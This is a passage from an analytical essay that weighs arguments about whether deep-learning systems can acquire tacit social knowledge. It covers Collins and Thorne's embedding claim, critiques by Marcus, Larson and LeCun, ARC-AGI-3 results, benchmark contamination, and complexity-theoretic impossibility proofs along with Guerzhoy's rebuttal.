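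Yet the models already had the knowledge they needed. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of six conditions. With no further instructions, the model never recommended driving. Adding facts about the user, including the model of his car and where he had parked it, raised the score to 30 per cent. Telling the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised it to 85 per cent. These instructions don't mention that the car has to be at the car wash, so the model must have been able to work that out from what it had already learned.

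The improvement was fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the same instructions on the next version, Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly 100 times out of 100. When the instructions were part of a much longer set, like one a company might use in a real product, the score fell to between 0 and 30 per cent. Collins could fairly reply that a member of society doesn't need instructions on how to think about a car wash. But an ability that appears and disappears with the wording of the instructions looks more like poor control over which of its knowledge the model uses than a permanent gap in what it has learned, and post-training might improve that control.

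### Did the models improve, or did the text?

A result in Collins and Thorne's own paper poses a difficulty for their explanation of ChatGPT's later success. After ChatGPT had learned to deal with the glass doors, Collins made the doors opaque again and had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled this version perfectly, though presumably nobody had published it. Collins and Thorne write that how it did so "remains a puzzle". If discussion of glass doors taught the model to check whether the contestant can already tell where the car is, it learned a general lesson from one example, as a person might.

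Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Avena and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped seven of their eight models, especially on problems designed to mislead intuition. If both versions of each model had learned from the same text, new text can't explain the difference. The exception among the seven models in the car-wash study was GPT-OSS-120B, which preferred driving in all six versions of that question. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and anyone can download it and run it unchanged. Unless the question was circulating by then, the model did not learn the answer from discussion of it.

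Some evidence points the other way. Collins and Thorne's panel included GPT-4o and o3, and both missed the point about the goat. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o3 from GPT-4o, a great deal of training in reasoning did not correct that mistake.

New discussion doesn't always bring quick improvement either. The blogger chorrocks reports in *The Carwash Test, Part II* that most models still failed a car-wash test in May 2026 that had been published in March. This is weak evidence, because two months may be too short for a blog post to reach a model's training data.

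Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping a copy of a model from before a question was published and writing variants of the question that they never publish. The variants should need the same insight in a different setting. For example, the contestant might keep goats and have lost her driving licence.

| Explanation | Old model, any version | New model, published question | New model, unpublished variants |
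|---|---|---|---|
| New text or an answer added by hand | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Better reasoning | Fails, or passes if it has more time to reason | Passes | Passes |

Success on close variants but not on distant ones would be an intermediate result. The test also needs controls in which the extra detail changes nothing, such as a version where the contestant keeps bees and has just passed her driving test. Otherwise a model could pass by always recommending the goat. The people compared with the model should get exactly the same questions.

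The questions should also be open-ended. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) takes a riddle about a dog that crosses a river without getting wet and turns it into a choice between a frozen river and a bald dog. A choice like this is easy to mark, but it gives the answer away. Avena and colleagues found that their models did worse without a list of options.

A new model may also do better on unpublished variants because it has read more text overall. To rule this out, a laboratory would have to train two models on the same text and change only the method. Even without that control, the test would be much more informative than waiting to see whether models learn to answer the apocalypse question, because both explanations now lead us to expect that they will. Contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in the training data, has made the published version nearly useless as evidence.

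### Thirteen kinds of failure

In June 2026 Collins and Thorne, with their colleagues Robert Evans and Paul Newbury, published a broader list of problems. *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* names 13 kinds of failure and traces them mainly to the sources from which models get their information. Three concern reflexivity, or a model's ability to judge its own knowledge. Four concern a model's dealings with people, and six are simple technical mistakes.

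Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) explains two of the ideas behind the list. People develop a "classroom sensibility" from an early age, which tells them whether information is reliable and when to admit that they are unsure. Language models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a sound basis for doing so. Collins described an example of this problem in his 2024 article, after asking ChatGPT who he was. Of the six books it credited to him, one apparently did not exist and two had altered versions of titles by other authors.

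The paper gives an example of each kind of failure, but an example shows only that a failure happens, not how often it happens or whether it will persist after the next change in training. The response imperative may also have a different cause. Developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, and people may prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance. If so, rewarding models for saying that they don't know would reduce the problem without socialising them. The list is a useful guide to what can go wrong with present systems, but the embedding claim needs a reason why some of these failures must remain.

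### Could a machine learn by listening?

Collins and Thorne accept that neural networks come closer to embedding than earlier kinds of AI did, and they say that they do not deny improvements from better architecture, scale or training. They write that their argument concerns a class of apparent improvements that depend mainly on human writing. This claim is much narrower than their statement elsewhere in the paper that models seem cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer". The narrower claim is probably true, because some improvements surely come from new text. But it is compatible with other improvements eventually producing an embedded machine.

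Collins and Thorne's largest concession is that a model that learned from spoken conversation could absorb some of the tacit knowledge it now misses, provided its exposure was structured, as a child's is. They think the technology is close to this or has already reached it, and they look forward to experiments on socialisation that would be unethical with human subjects. A researcher might, for instance, train one model first on only the conversation of a few families and then on text, train another on the same material in random order, and compare their judgements.

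The core rule permits changes to both the order and the material of training, so the missing structure, like the missing speech, is not an invariant. Providing that structure might be too expensive, but Collins and Thorne don't estimate the cost.

They object to feeding speech into models mainly because they think it would be dangerous. Scientists control who takes part in their discussions, and nobody would have that kind of control over a machine that learned continually from everybody's conversation. This is a reason for caution, but it assumes that the method would have some effect. Experts might also keep the machine out of the meetings where they talk freely, but they could do the same to a machine that resulted from the breakthrough Collins hopes for.

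## Do arguments from a missing ingredient survive the record since 2018?

Besides socialisation, critics have said that machines lack abstraction, a certain kind of inference, a model of the physical world, and the ability to keep learning. Their arguments share a common form, in which X stands for the missing ingredient.

1. A fully embedded computer needs X.
2. Current techniques lack X.
3. No incremental change to current techniques supplies X.

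Without the third premise, the first two show only that today's systems are not embedded. An eight-year-old who wants to be an engineer needs algebra and doesn't know any yet, but that doesn't show that ordinary schooling can't produce engineers.

Critics usually put most of their work into the second premise, because anyone can demonstrate a failure by typing a sentence into a chatbot and publishing the silly answer. The third premise is about systems that nobody has built yet, so supporting it requires either an invariant that holds for all of them or a minimum resource requirement that nobody can meet.

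Most of these critics were also writing about human-level intelligence, so their arguments need a further step before they apply to embedding in society. A Level III machine may work by any mechanism, so an argument that it lacks X succeeds only if the performance itself requires X.

### Marcus and the odd numbers

Marcus listed ten problems with deep learning in 2018, including its need for large amounts of data, its poor handling of cause and effect, and its reliance on the world staying much the same. He traced many of them to one weakness, that networks did well on cases close to their training data but badly on cases further away.

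His simplest illustration was a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to output the same number they were given. The networks received each number in binary, with one input unit per digit, and he trained them only on even numbers. They could then repeat some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on every odd number, answering 14 when given 15, for example.

The way such networks learn explains why. An even number in binary always ends in 0, so the last input unit was off in every training example. Gradient descent changes a connection in proportion to the signal coming through it, so the connections from that unit never changed. The last output unit learned to stay off. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, the network copied the first three digits and put a 0 at the end, producing 1110, which is 14. Marcus found that adding more units or more layers made no difference.

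Critics rarely give a reason for the third premise, but Marcus does here. The network will not learn the last digit however many even numbers it is trained on. But it can learn it if the training data include enough odd numbers, and Marcus knew of other solutions. Convolution, which applies the same detector at every position in an image, had already solved the equivalent problem for objects that appear in different places. He concluded that there was no general solution "as yet", which is a version of the second premise.

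Developers then vastly broadened the training data, a remedy Marcus had thought more useful for images than for language. One of his examples was the invented word "schmister", meaning a sister over 10 but under 21. A person who hears the definition can immediately say whether she has any schmisters, and Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition this way. Two years later, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words and asked it to use each in a sentence. GPT-3 did this competently without further training.

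The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that most of the flaws Marcus had listed in earlier models were quickly fixed in later ones. Marcus agreed that the later models were probably more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. He could be right, since a model may learn the answers to a critic's questions without learning anything more general. But if that is all that happens, new models should do about as well as old ones on a newly written test.

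### What Marcus thinks now

Marcus now says that events have vindicated him. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. The release included the software around the language model, called a harness, but not the model itself. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to one file of 3,167 lines, much of it if-then rules with 486 branch points. He called this classical symbolic AI and said that Anthropic had taken the approach he had been urging on the field for 25 years.

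An opinion column, Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), gives some support to both sides. It cites an estimate by university researchers that 98.4 per cent of the published code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. That figure doesn't measure how much the rules contribute, because the model was never part of the code. The column also reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, deletes unnecessary instructions and code with each new model. He said nearly everything left, apart from the visual interface, is security, permissions and automatic checks.

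Rules matter most where people want certainty. In 2024 OpenAI wanted a model to always answer in an exact format. Training alone got it to 93 per cent on the company's test, and it reached 100 per cent only when engineers added a rule that made any other format impossible. This is a good argument for using hybrids in work such as payroll, but a member of society doesn't have to be right every time.

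In September 2026 Marcus found more vindication in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model kept notes while playing unfamiliar computer games and invented a compact algebraic shorthand for each one. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", listed changes to two coloured mechanisms in order. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, the Physics Forums user gleem quotes Marcus as calling it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of a world.

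This may well confirm his first premise, that flexible reasoning needs something like symbols. But it counts against the third, because the model wrote the shorthand itself, and so had learned to supply at least some of the symbols said to be missing. Nobody had built the rules of the games into the model, and the harness only passed it the game and saved the notes it selected.

Marcus does not think the job is finished. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) reports that large models still have problems with reliable symbolic reasoning. According to Infobae, in an interview published in November he called the additions to language models patches and said that we have to start from scratch. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in April that one of those patched systems was the very marriage of neural and symbolic methods he had spent his career advocating. He explained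 in April that hybrids are only the first of four steps he had set out in 2020, and that he expected the other three to come in time. His claim then was that scaling alone won't reach the goal, not that the goal is out of reach.

### Larson and the dog's bowl

The computer scientist Erik Larson based his argument in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on a distinction that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce drew between three kinds of inference. If a man knows that a leaking pipe always wets his kitchen floor, and that the pipe is leaking, he can deduce that the floor will be wet. If the floor has been wet on each of the last ten Mondays, he can infer by induction that it will be wet next Monday. If he comes home to a wet floor, sees the dog's bowl upside down, and guesses that the dog knocked it over, he is using abduction, which means guessing at what would explain what he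 sees.

Larson argued that understanding language and everyday life constantly depends on abduction. Symbolic AI performed deduction, machine learning performs induction, and he argued that doing more of either cannot produce abduction. Nobody knew how to program abduction, so he concluded that success at narrow tasks was not progress towards general intelligence. He regarded the future of human-level AI as unknown. He disputed the belief that it was inevitable and already on the way, but did not say it was impossible.

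Larson defends the third premise most explicitly of the critics discussed here, but he confuses how a system learns with what it can do afterwards. Training a network may be a form of induction, but that doesn't mean the trained network can only perform induction. Natural selection makes no inferences, yet it produced animals that can guess why the floor is wet.

The unfamiliar games are a modest test of abduction, because a player has to guess the rules and the goal from a few observations. In one set of runs, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added combat rules, modelled the patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. Forming and testing a hypothesis in this way is close to what Peirce meant by abduction.

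Larson could reply that a wet kitchen floor has an unlimited number of possible explanations, compared with the few a game offers. The water might have come from the dog, the upstairs neighbour, a burst bag of ice or a child with a hose, and the man's skill lies in thinking of the right few. This is a fair reason not to generalise from the games. But it is a difference in the size of the problem, and Larson would need a further argument to show that learning can't work on the larger one.

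### LeCun and the physical world

LeCun argues more narrowly that large language models learn from text, that text leaves out most of how the world behaves, and that a machine needs a world model, an internal model it can use to predict the results of its actions and plan. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* reports his claim that a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through sight and touch than a typical language model trains on. The model's training text is about 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at twelve hours a day.

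The comparison shows how much raw data is missing from text, but not how much of it a speaker needs. People blind from a very early age miss most of that data and still become fluent.

A network may also form a model of a world it has only read about. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, although nobody had shown it a board. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to match. The experiment shows that text can yield a world model, but because an Othello board has only 64 squares and its rules never change, it does not show that text can yield an adequate model of a kitchen.

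Even if LeCun is right about language models, his argument does not support the embedding claim under the core rule, because the alternative he proposes is also a deep network trained by gradient descent. It would learn mainly from video and predict a summary of what will happen next rather than every pixel. If LeCun built a fully embedded machine this way, he would have refuted Collins.

Many specialists share his doubts about scaling. Infobae cites a March 2025 survey of 475 of them, in which 76 per cent thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. The survey shows what experts believed at the time, but companies have since done much more than scale up.

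### The sum behind compounding errors

LeCun has another argument, which he presented in talks from 2023. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. If every token has a small chance, e, of taking the answer off course, and the answer can never recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1 per cent per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of containing no errors. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, the chance is about one in 22,000. To get all 1,000 tokens right 99 per cent of the time, the model would have to cut its error rate to about one token in 100,000. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

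The arithmetic is right, but it rests on two assumptions. One is that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. In practice, a model is more likely to go wrong on a hard question than on an easy one. Suppose it makes no errors on nine questions out of ten, and on the tenth it gets 1 per cent of tokens wrong. The average error rate is still 0.1 per cent, but nine answers in ten are entirely right, whatever their length.

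The other assumption is that an error is permanent. If the model catches and corrects nine errors out of ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.01 per cent and the chance of a correct answer of 1,000 tokens rises to 90 per cent. This only postpones the decline, because uncorrected errors still accumulate. The decline stops if an answer that has gone off course can always get back. If it has a chance c of doing so at each token, then in the long run it is on course for a fraction c/(e + c) of the time. When c is 1 per cent, this fraction is about 91 per cent, and it does not fall as the answer gets longer.

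| Assumption, with the same average rate of slips | On course at 1,000 tokens | On course at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no recovery | 37% | 0.005% |
| All errors fall on one question in ten | 90% | 90% |
| Nine errors in ten corrected, the rest permanent | 90% | 37% |
| A 1% chance of recovery at every token | 91% | 91% |

Experiments are needed to tell whether real models recover. The Infobae columnist, who builds such systems for companies, writes that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps in a row would lose track of its task, and often failed to recover when a tool returned an error. He says these faults have become less serious, though none has disappeared, and credits better models and harnesses that check the work. In one of Astra's games, the notes at frame 708 still recorded the player's position and direction, and that he was carrying nothing.

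Errors do less damage in conversation than the formula suggests, because the other person can also correct them. But a machine that stays on course only because people keep correcting it is still an asymmetrical prosthesis.

### Learning after release

The missing ingredient that bears most directly on embedding is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills while in use. A machine that stopped learning when it was released would gradually become like the robot in the shed. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) makes the lack of continual learning one of its main objections to language models, whose knowledge comes almost entirely from training done in advance. Voss's company promotes a rival approach, but that doesn't make the objection wrong.

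Świechowski gave a good example of what such a machine misses. If someone has tried to fool an image classifier with every picture so far, it can't infer from this that what looks like a cat in the next picture probably isn't one. It would need a record of its dealings with that person.

A language model can do this as long as the earlier exchanges are in its context, the text it can read when it answers. The notes that agents keep serve the same purpose, but both methods suit facts better than skills. An agent can note that Mr Evans dislikes being called Dave, but it would be much harder to write down how to tell when he is joking. The tacit knowledge Collins describes consists mostly of skills like this.

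Engineers can also keep training the weights after release, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting. The same connections store many different things, so changing them for a new task can worsen the network's performance on old ones. Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces the damage. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind published another method, which slows changes to the connections that matter most for earlier tasks. Both methods only partly prevent forgetting, but they show that it is a matter of degree, and both were available at T0.

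Companies also have reasons to keep a released model fixed. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Users taught it to make racist remarks, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. A company with hundreds of millions of users would not want any one of them to be able to change the model for everyone else. So the lack of continual learning in products is weak evidence that nobody could provide it.

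What a model retains can greatly affect its performance over short periods. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the unfamiliar games when the official harness discarded its reasoning after every move. When OpenAI ran the same model with software that kept the reasoning and summarised older material, it claimed a score above the 30 per cent achieved by the leading model at the time.

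These games test only brief learning. ARC Prize's human players attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes. Collins needed nearly a decade to become conversant with gravitational-wave physics. Nobody has shown that a machine can complete an apprenticeship of that length using notes, summaries and occasional retraining. Of the four arguments, this one has been weakened the least, but it applies only to current machines because the critics have not shown that retraining must fail.

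### What became of the trophy and the suitcase?

Collins called sentences like the one about the trophy "disenchantment devices", and told Richards that they stop people being enchanted by computers' apparent intelligence. In 2011, Hector Levesque had proposed a test made of such sentences as an improvement on the Turing test. In the first round of a 2016 competition, the best program answered 58 per cent of similar questions correctly.

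Machines improved quickly after that. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that several systems had passed 90 per cent by 2019, a year after Collins's book came out. Marcus was a co-author, and Davis had helped to design the test. Other researchers wrote WinoGrande, a larger and harder collection of about 44,000 problems, and removed those that a program could solve from superficial associations between words. People got 94 per cent of these right, and the best system in 2019 got 79 per cent. OpenAI reported 87.5 per cent for GPT-4 in 2023.

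In 2021 Collins gave another reason for discounting the 90 per cent. He wrote that people normally score around 100, and that the gap looked to him like a difference in quality rather than quantity. But when David Bender measured human performance on the original test in 2015, people got about 92 per cent right, which would make the gap only about two points.

Collins's other reply, that new failures would keep turning up, does not cancel the success. If failing a test is evidence for a claim, passing it must be evidence against the claim. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that networks lack some ingredient. She thinks a network has a 95 per cent chance of failing the test if it lacks the ingredient and a 60 per cent chance if it doesn't. If it fails, she should become only slightly more confident, at 86 per cent, because she expected it to fail anyway. If it passes, she should drop to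 33 per cent.

The alternative is that the trophy sentence was never a good test, which is probably true. Collins wrote that the translator did not know "the social world of trophies and suitcases", but solving the problem requires only knowing that a thing has to be smaller than its container. On that view, Google Translate's failure in 2018 was no better evidence about embedding than the later successes were.

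### Games that nobody had seen

A better test of Marcus's underlying problem would use tasks that the model can't have encountered before. ARC-AGI, first released in 2019, is a series of such tests based on abstract puzzles. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

To make his case in 2018, Marcus described a system that had learned to play the Atari game Breakout but failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. One challenge he proposed was to build a machine that could apply what it learned in one game to another. A system that knew only the games it was trained on would do very badly on ARC-AGI-3, although that test is not quite the challenge Marcus proposed.

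The models did very badly at first. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model had scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records a score of 30.16 per cent four months later. Since September, ARC Prize has published results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

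| Date in 2026 | Best score, Standard harness | Best score, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.50% | – |
| July | 30.16% | – |
| September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | 81.2% | 100% |

The first column gives the fair comparison over time. Its November figure comes from Infobae, which does not name the model. The 100 per cent is GPT-6.2's score from ARC Prize's *Results*. That list does not state the harness, but its scores for other models match those Infobae gives for the Provider Adapter.

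ARC Prize's staff had expected that even models that solved a game would continue to need many more moves than a person, because they would have to explore more. They had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of moves on each level. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Marcus's complaint about data therefore still holds for training, since language models need vastly more text than any child hears, but after training some of them can learn a new game from less experience than a person needs.

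ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but this may be true of a group of people and not of each person in it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the equivalent claim for the second version of the test means that at least two people solved each puzzle, out of between two and ten who tried it. So a model that scores 81 per cent has not necessarily done worse than the average person.

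The high scores also come from only a few models. In October 2026 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scores of 94.5 per cent on the first version of the test, 78.1 per cent on the second and only 5.81 per cent on the third. If we had judged it by the first two versions, we would have greatly overestimated how well it could cope with something new. This supports Marcus's view that success on one set of examples can leave an underlying weakness in place, although the leading models show that the weakness need not be permanent.

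LeCun should find the games relevant too. According to etailment's *LLMs sind keine AGI* (2026), he repeated his criticism of language models at a conference in Malmö in September and defined intelligence as the ability to solve new problems. ARC-AGI-3 tests that ability in a small, artificial setting. ARC Prize says that the games are deterministic, have fixed goals and do not capture how open-ended the real world is. It also says that Astra's result does not make Astra a general intelligence. The games require no conversation, so they do not test repair.

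### Do the scores mean anything?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that test scores are poor evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench, in which a model must fix real faults in published software and the software's own tests are used to check the fix. The best systems had solved about 80 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

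Contamination inflates a model's score, while tests that reject correct work lower it. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 per cent. A score above that might partly reflect how well the model remembered the answers that the faulty tests accept.

Landgrebe and Smith describe other ways in which scores mislead. When researchers hid the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, some models could guess them, which is hard to explain unless the models had already seen the question. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detected such contamination in all circumstances. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. This can raise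 the published score through luck alone. If ten versions are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will on average be 15 points above their true level.

This illustrates Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials relied on them for control. Similarly, a school that trains its pupils only for the exam may get better marks without teaching them more.

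Private and newly written tests are the natural way to guard against contamination. SWE-bench Pro uses code that its makers kept back or obtained from companies. When it came out, leading models scored about 23 per cent on it, while similar models scored more than 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith fairly warn that the new problems were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap. They also accept that models keep improving on contamination-resistant tests, though the gains are smaller.

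ARC-AGI-3 is awkward for their position because it shows very fast improvement on games that ARC Prize does not publish. They predict that tests with hidden and constantly renewed material would show that machines cannot cope with anything absent from their training. Scores had already risen from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent when they wrote this in October. They could answer that the games are not constantly renewed and are much simpler than the changing conditions their mathematical argument is about.

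A private test has limits too. The company that runs a model receives the games whenever the model plays them, so keeping them secret depends partly on trust. ARC Prize also published 25 games, and a developer could make thousands more in the same style and train a model on them. The model would still have to work out each new game in the test, so this would not be contamination, but its score would be weaker evidence of how it handles something of a different kind. The harness can also matter as much as the model. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9 per cent with one harness and 99.1 per cent with the other.

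### Which failures get fixed?

Networks have overcome many of the failures that critics cited as signs of a missing ingredient. They can use a newly defined word, resolve the pronoun in the trophy sentence, and work out the rules of a game they have never seen. Critics who concluded from such failures that deep learning could not supply the ingredient were mistaken, or at least had too little evidence. Someone who now draws the same conclusion from a 2026 model's mistake needs to explain why this mistake is different.

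The successes don't show that embedding is within reach, because they are an unrepresentative sample of the things machines once failed to do. Most are tasks that take a few minutes and that a computer can mark, so engineers could try a change, check the score, and try again the same day. Other problems on Marcus's list have been harder to solve. He complained in 2018 that engineers could not guarantee how a network would behave in new circumstances, and in 2026 he was still calling AI an unpredictable, "jagged" mess.

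A computer can't score embedding in human society the way it scores a game, because testing for it takes months among people. The speed at which game scores rose is therefore a poor guide to how quickly machines will get better at becoming part of society.

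## Has anyone proved mathematically that current methods cannot get there?

Two groups of researchers have offered mathematical arguments that, if correct, would settle the question. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that learning to behave like a person would take an astronomical amount of computation. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can construct the mathematical model that a machine with human intelligence would need.

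If either argument is sound, the embedding claim is true, and for a stronger reason than the one Collins gives. But both arguments also cover methods nobody has invented yet, so they would rule out the breakthrough he hopes for.

### An engineer with perfect data

The first argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a machine that behaves like a person. Ingenia can collect error-free examples of human behaviour, each consisting of a situation and what somebody did in it. Ingenia may also use any learning method, including future ones, free of charge. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is infeasible under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers, who work with messy text from the internet.

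To prove anything about the task, they have to state it exactly. Each situation, s, is a string of n binary digits, and each behaviour belongs to a finite set, B. For every situation there is a smaller set, Bₛ, of things a person might do. The examples come from a probability distribution, D, which determines how often each situation and behaviour occurs. Ingenia has to find a program, A, no longer than some limit K, such that

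Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do in a situation drawn at random from D. On the right, |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a small margin. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia's method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of finding such a program shrinks no faster than that.

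This is a very low standard. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might do any of ten. A random guess would be right 1 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and the required margin over chance is 1/n², Ingenia's program has to be right only 1.01 per cent of the time.

### The proof

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. Doubling n from 50 to 100 makes the work take eight times as long if the time grows as n³, but about a million billion times as long if it grows as 2ⁿ.

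Van Rooij and colleagues set out to prove that Ingenia's problem is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, in scheduling, logic and elsewhere, that nobody has yet found a fast way to solve. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, but nobody has proved it, so the result is conditional on that conjecture.

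The proof uses a second problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example pairs a string of digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts the single digit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which, given a promise that one of the two is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable in the same conditional sense, even though the two cases are so far apart.

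Suppose Ingenia had a fast method. We could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings as situations and the single digits as behaviours. If a perfect program exists, the method will sometimes find a program that beats chance. If no short program can beat chance, the method will never find one that does. We can tell the two cases apart by testing the programs it finds on new examples.

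For example, suppose the method works one time in ten, and when it works, its program is right 60 per cent of the time. If we run it 50 times, it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of failing every time. We then test each program on 2,000 new examples, where a program that only guesses will hardly ever score above 55 per cent. If any of the 50 programs scores above 55 per cent, a perfect program almost certainly exists, and if none does, it almost certainly doesn't. A fast method for Ingenia's problem would therefore be a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara's result rules out.

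Applied to human behaviour, the theorem would supply the lower bound on resources that the embedding claim otherwise lacks. A machine that counted as embedded because of its performance would have to do what a person might do far more often than chance, so it would have to meet Ingenia's standard. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that engineers could not avoid the theorem by working in stages. If they could build language, perception and reasoning separately and then join them, all with few resources, they could also build the whole with few resources, which the theorem rules out.

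### Two meanings of D

The proof's weak point is the distribution, D. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D stands for two things. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce it as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, and their appendix requires the method to succeed "regardless of the distribution".

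With the second meaning, the proof can work, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program can produce. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. Modern ciphers depend on it, because a short program with the key can scramble a message quickly, but the result looks random to anyone without the key. The proof does not establish whether human behaviour is as hard to learn as a cipher.

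Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of pictures labelled with what they show. Nothing in the proof would change if the situations were these pictures and the behaviours were their labels, so it would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to label them. But a deep network did so successfully in 2012. The same reasoning would even apply to telling dark pictures from bright ones, which a program can do by averaging the brightness of the pixels.

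Ingenia's standard for human conversation is also so low that a program could meet it without learning anything. The program could answer every remark with "Sorry, could you say that again?", which might be a reasonable answer to one remark in a hundred. A random string of letters of the same length is almost never something a person would say. The program would therefore beat chance by about one percentage point, however long the remarks are, and that is enough to meet the standard. Yet van Rooij and colleagues write that existing AI systems necessarily fail to meet it.

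A useful theorem would need a higher standard, since nobody would call that program a member of society. The paper uses a low standard to make its result stronger, but that standard is easy to meet for human behaviour.

The mistake also affects how they treat evidence. They write that anyone who thinks an AI system is very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". If the theorem were about human behaviour, they could reasonably infer this, just as an engineer shown a supposed perpetual motion machine can infer that it has a hidden power source. Without that support, their claim only gives a reason to ignore any test that a machine passes.

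### Hard in general, easy in particular

Guerzhoy compares the error to calling a particular logic problem hard because problems of its type are hard in general. His example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding a way to make all the conditions in a list true at once.

Suppose someone is drawing up a guest list from 60 people, subject to rules such as "Ann, Bob or Carol must come" and "Dave, Erin or Frank must stay away". There are 2⁶⁰ possible lists, so a computer checking a billion per second would need about 36 years to try them all. Much better methods exist, but nobody knows one that is fast for every set of rules.

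If every rule involves only two people, the problem becomes easy. Suppose the rules include "Ann or Bob must come" and "Bob or Carol must stay away". If Ann does not come, Bob must, and then Carol must not. The planner follows this chain until it ends or contradicts itself. If it ends, he keeps those decisions and moves on to someone he hasn't decided about. If it contradicts itself, he tries again with Ann on the list, and if that fails too, no guest list will work. With 60 people there are at most 120 chains to follow. The method fails with a rule about three people, such as "Ann, Bob or Carol must come", because leaving out Ann doesn't determine which of the other two must come.

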